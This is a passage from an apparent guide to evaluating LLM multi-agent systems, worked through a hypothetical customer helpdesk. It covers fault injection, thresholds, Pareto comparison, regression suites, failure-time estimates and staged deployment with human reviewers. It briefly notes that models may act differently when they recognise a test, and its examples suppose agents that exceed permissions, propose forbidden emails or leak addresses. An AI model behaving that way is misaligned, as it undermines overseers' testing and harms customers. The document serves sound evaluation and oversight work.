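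Results also depend on the software framework. Zhou and colleagues tested only AutoGen and limit their conclusions to the settings they evaluated. A framework that automatically resends lost messages would prevent some of the failures they measured. Even a good rule for selecting an architecture can fail on newer models. The scaling study's rule picked the wrong architecture for three of them.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in deployment.

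The injected faults may also differ from those that occur in operation. Zhou and colleagues built their list from 31 sources, including communication standards and earlier research. This is a good way to find possible faults, but it doesn't show how often each one happens. The MCP study drew its faults from real reports, which probably overstate the share of permanent faults.

The mix of faults can change the result a lot. Suppose the helpdesk fails in 10% of runs with a timeout, 60% with an outdated record and 40% with an incomplete message. If the evaluator injects each fault equally often, the average failure rate is about 37%. If the helpdesk's logs show that 90% of its faults are timeouts and 5% are of each other kind, the expected rate is

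0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 14%.

The second figure is a better estimate of performance in use, but only if the logs record every kind of fault equally well. Incomplete messages often raise no error, so the logs probably undercount them, which would make 14% too optimistic. To estimate how many are missing, the team has to compare what one agent sent with what the next received in a random sample of runs, including runs that looked normal.

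## Choosing between configurations and retesting after a change

Once the helpdesk team trusts its measurements, it can put the results for A and B side by side.

| Illustration | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 78% | 75% |
| Tokens per success | 51,300 | 80,000 |
| Clean-conditional loss when the shipping evidence is lost | 80% | 24% |
| Containment rate | 25% | 70% |
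| Violation rate | 12% | 2% |
| Compliant success | 69% | 74% |

A is ahead on task success and cost, and B is ahead on everything else. The gaps in task success and compliant success could be due to chance, but the other gaps are too large for chance to explain.

### Adding the measures together

A weighted sum turns each measure into a score from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. The team can subtract the loss and the violation rate each from 1 so that higher is better. Suppose it scores token use as 1 − (tokens per success / 100,000). The team leaves compliant success out of the sum because including it would count success and violations twice.

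| Illustration | A's score | B's score | Equal weights | Cost-focused weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Cost | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Robustness | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Containment | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Rule adherence | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, B wins by 0.68 to 0.52. With the cost-focused weights, A wins by 0.62 to 0.55.

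The scale affects the result as much as the weights do. If the team divides tokens by 1,000,000 instead of 100,000, the cost scores become 0.95 and 0.92, and B wins by 0.84 to 0.80 even with the cost-focused weights. This happens because the larger divisor shrinks the difference between the cost scores to a tenth of its former size, while the weights and measurements stay the same.

A weighted sum also lets task success offset rule violations. Under the cost-focused weights, 10 more percentage points of violations lower the score by 0.01, and 2.5 more points of task success raise it by the same amount. Over 500 runs, about 13 more successes would offset 50 more runs with violations. Few organisations would accept that trade if the violations were leaked addresses.

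### Thresholds first, then the best of what remains

If some requirements are non-negotiable, the team can set minimum standards for them and compare only the configurations that meet those standards. Suppose it requires a violation rate of at most 4%, a containment rate of at least 50% and a clean-conditional loss of at most 40%. A fails all three, and no improvement in its success rate or cost would change that. B's measured rates meet all three. If neither configuration had met the standards, the team would deploy neither, whereas a weighted sum would still have ranked one of them first.

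A threshold does not distinguish between configurations that pass, so one with a 3.9% violation rate counts the same as one with 0.1%. The team should therefore rank them by compliant success, which still rewards having fewer violations.

### Configurations that no other beats

The third method finds the Pareto set, which contains every configuration that no other configuration dominates. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This method needs no weights or thresholds.

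Suppose the team also tests configuration C, which adds a sixth agent to B to reread every draft. C succeeds in 74% of runs, uses 95,000 tokens per success, has a compliant success rate of 73%, and matches B on the other measures. B dominates C, so the team can drop C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the team still has to choose between them.

This method rules out fewer configurations as the number of measures grows. If two configurations were equally likely to lead on each of six unrelated measures, one would dominate the other only 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% of the time. The results are also noisy. C's one-point deficit in task success could easily be due to chance, so C might actually succeed more often than B. Before dropping C, the team should check whether the interval includes an improvement large enough to justify the extra tokens.

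*Assessing Sovereignty in Multi-Agent Collaborations* argues for constrained multi-objective optimisation, which combines thresholds with this kind of comparison. It studies agents that act for different organisations and must balance private incentives, shared objectives and operational limits. Most existing benchmarks reduce these to single scores. In experiments with the Camel framework, Pareto dominance and a measure called hypervolume revealed behaviour that single scores hid. This supports the claim that single scores lose information, but it does not show that deployers who use the method choose better systems.

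Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of configurations matches or beats, measured from a chosen reference point. With task success and containment as the only measures and zero as the reference point for both, B covers 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. Adding A increases this by only 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, because A beats B only on task success, and only by 0.03. If the reference point for task success is raised to 75%, B covers nothing, because its success rate doesn't exceed 75%. Hypervolume therefore still depends on someone's judgement about what counts as a poor result.

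### Who sets the thresholds

The main difficulty with thresholds is deciding who sets them, because anyone who sets them after seeing the results can pick the winner. With a containment minimum of 75% instead of 50%, neither configuration would pass. With a violation limit of 15%, a containment minimum of 20% and a loss limit of 85%, both would pass, and a team that then ranked them by raw success would choose A.

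Two Gradient Institute reports, both prepared with Australian government support, leave this decision to the deployer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) excludes whether a risk is acceptable from its scope, because that depends on the organisation and the use. In their August 2026 report for the government, Reid and colleagues add that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor.

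This is reasonable, but the deploying organisation saves money when the limits are loose, while its customers bear much of the harm from a leaked address. It helps if someone who is responsible for privacy and didn't build the system sets the limits before the first run. A human baseline also makes a limit easier to defend, and the 2025 report recommends comparing agents with human teams where figures exist. If the helpdesk's staff break a hard rule in 1% of their emails, a limit of 4% would allow worse service than customers get now.

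### Testing the unfavourable end of the interval

B's measured violation rate of 2% is below the 4% limit, but its true rate may not be. The 500 runs are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, which gives a Wilson upper bound of 4.7% at 95% confidence. The bound is one-sided because only a rate that is too high would be a problem. So the team can't yet claim that B meets the standard. If the team doubled the tasks to 200 and the measured rate stayed at 2%, the upper bound would fall to 3.7% and B would pass.

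For containment, the unfavourable end is the lower one. B's is about 64%, comfortably above 50%.

If the team looked only at measured rates, a configuration whose true violation rate was exactly 4% would pass about half the time. Using the unfavourable end of the interval reduces this to about 5%. It also removes an incentive to test too little. The noise in a small test can help a poor configuration pass on its measured rate, but it also widens the interval, which makes passing on the unfavourable end harder. However, a good configuration may fail until the team has collected more data.

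The same reasoning applies when a test finds no violations at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent runs is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

A helpdesk that sends 10,000 emails a month could have 60 violations a month and still have a 5% chance of showing none in such a test. When a test finds no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent runs. For the helpdesk's 167 effective runs, the limit is about 1.8%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent runs without a violation.

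Repeating ordinary tasks is therefore a poor way to rule out rare failures. Reid and colleagues recommend adversarial tests and deliberate disturbances instead. They also suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. Multiplying has no effect when the observed rate is zero, so the team should apply the factor to the upper limit. With a factor of 3, the upper limit of 0.6% becomes 1.8%. Their report gives no measured values for the factor, so choosing 3 is a judgement.

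### Retesting after a change

Suppose the team deploys B, then rewrites the drafting agent's prompt a month later. Reid and colleagues warn that after a change in wording or a new tool, "one is effectively testing a different agent". Repeating the whole comparison after every edit would take thousands of runs, so Paduraru and colleagues propose rerunning a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks and stored failures, after each change.

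They define the regression rate as the share of tasks that passed under the old configuration but fail under the new one. To pass, a run must complete the task and satisfy every required contract. For the helpdesk, a suite of 60 tasks might give these results:

| Illustration | Passes with the new prompt | Fails with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the old prompt | 46 | 4 |
| Failed with the old prompt | 7 | 3 |

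The regression rate is 4/50, or 8%. Total passes rose from 50 to 53, so the overall pass rate alone would not have shown that four tasks had stopped passing.

But the new prompt may not have caused those four failures. Under the earlier assumption about correlation, rerunning the old prompt would turn about 0.5 × 10/60 ≈ 8% of its passes into failures. The team should therefore run each task several times with each prompt. A serious violation, such as a leaked address, deserves investigation even if it occurs only once.

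Paduraru and colleagues recommend separate regression rates for task success, contract compliance and the mediator's decisions. If a new prompt made the agents propose more forbidden emails and the mediator blocked them all, compliance would look the same, but the rate for the mediator's decisions would show the change.

### Choosing what goes in the suite

Stored failures accumulate, and many test nearly the same thing. Paduraru and colleagues label each failure by the first contract it violated, the type and risk of the action, the interface involved and the kind of fault. They look for a small set of failures that covers every serious contract seen so far, with representative examples of the interfaces and actions. They also add some ordinary tasks that passed, to catch a drop in quality.

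Suppose the helpdesk has six stored failures:

| Stored failure (illustration) | First violated contract | Interface | Fault type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify before acting | Service | Timeout |
| 2 | Verify before acting | Service | Partial response |
| 3 | Least privilege | Memory | Outdated record |
| 4 | Verify before acting | Retrieval | Outdated record |
| 5 | Least privilege | Service | Timeout |
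| 6 | Progress | Service | Timeout |

Failures 2, 3, 4 and 6 cover every contract, interface and fault type in the table, so the suite can leave out 1 and 5. But only failure 5 tests whether a timeout leads an agent to exceed its permissions, so it should stay if timeouts are common and permissions matter.

The suite also should not reuse stored tool responses after the tool changes, just as it should not reuse stored model replies after the prompt changes. If the shipping service renames its date field, a test that returns the old response will pass while the live helpdesk fails.

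A new model warrants a fuller retest that includes the injected faults, because Jia and colleagues found that a stronger model can make a system more robust to one fault and less robust to another. Reid and colleagues advise rechecking an LLM judge against human labels whenever the task content, topology, agents' model or judge changes.

Paduraru and colleagues suggest accepting a change only if compliance, containment and utility stay within limits set in advance. They propose this as future work and haven't tested it. A small test suite can enforce such limits only loosely. Even if all 50 cases that passed before the change had passed again, the true regression rate could still be about 6%.

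Small losses can also add up. If a team compares each version only with the one before, five updates that each lower success by 2 points could lower it by 10 points in total without any single update exceeding a 3-point limit. The 2025 Gradient report recommends comparing later results with those from the initial deployment, which would reveal the decline.

### Mean time between failures

A system that runs continuously also needs a measure of how long it usually works before it fails. Paduraru and colleagues define an episode as a sequence of tasks under one configuration, during which memory and other state can carry over. They count the steps until the first trace-contract failure, or until the episode ends if none occurs, and average these counts over all episodes to get the mean time between failures.

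This average treats an episode that ended without a failure as if it had failed on its last step. Suppose the helpdesk runs four episodes of up to 400 steps. Two fail, at steps 80 and 320, and the other two reach step 400 without failing. The formula gives

(80 + 320 + 400 + 400) / 4 = 300 steps.

But the system ran for 1,200 steps in total and failed twice. If the chance of failure is the same at every step, the better estimate is

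1,200 / 2 = 600 steps,

or about 75 emails at 8 steps each. The original formula can never give more than 400 here, however reliable the system is. If all four episodes had ended without a failure, it would give exactly 400, while the data would show with 95% confidence that the mean is at least about 530 steps.

The estimate of 600 steps is also based on only two failures, so its 95% interval runs from about 170 to 5,000 steps. The team would need many more episodes to compare A with B on this measure.

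The chance of failure may also rise as outdated notes build up in memory. A survival curve, which plots the share of episodes still free of failures at each step, shows this better than a single average. In the example, the curve falls to 75% at step 80 and 50% at step 320. Serious failures should have their own curve, since a leaked address and a stalled ticket would otherwise count the same.

### Releasing the system in stages

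The two Gradient reports offer guidance on moving from testing to deployment. They draw on published research about failures, but neither measures whether teams that follow the guidance have fewer failures after release.

The 2025 report describes four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in a sandbox, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the team should find out why before continuing. For example, if B breaks rules in 2% of sandbox runs but 6% of pilot emails, the sandbox tasks may be too easy. Reid and colleagues also warn that the extra people in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once those people leave.

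In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and few permitted actions, and injecting faults into the whole system as it grows. The communication-fault study supports testing the whole system. With the same models, changing the workflow changed success under faults by about 50 points, and tests of individual agents would not have revealed this difference.

The 2026 report also divides deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents:

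| Tier | Who governs the agents | Advice on testing and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | Test the complete system in stages and inject faults |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow shared rules | Test jointly, share incident reports and monitor the whole population of agents |
| Open environment | No common authority | Assume other agents may be hostile, track the system's own behaviour against a fixed baseline and update the tests regularly |

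The helpdesk seems to belong in the first tier because one company runs all five agents. But if a customer uses a personal agent to write the emails, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't govern. The team probably wrote its test emails with human customers in mind, so they may then be a poor guide. Reid and colleagues expect tests in an open environment to go out of date as other agents change, even if the company changes nothing of its own.

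Monitoring should also cover the people who supervise the agents. B contains many of its faults by handing customers to a human, which works only if reviewers have time to read carefully. The 2026 report suggests limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known errors in the queue to see how many they catch. If the helpdesk's reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors in a quiet week but only 30 in a busy one, the team should add reviewers or slow the agents down before sending the reviewers more work.
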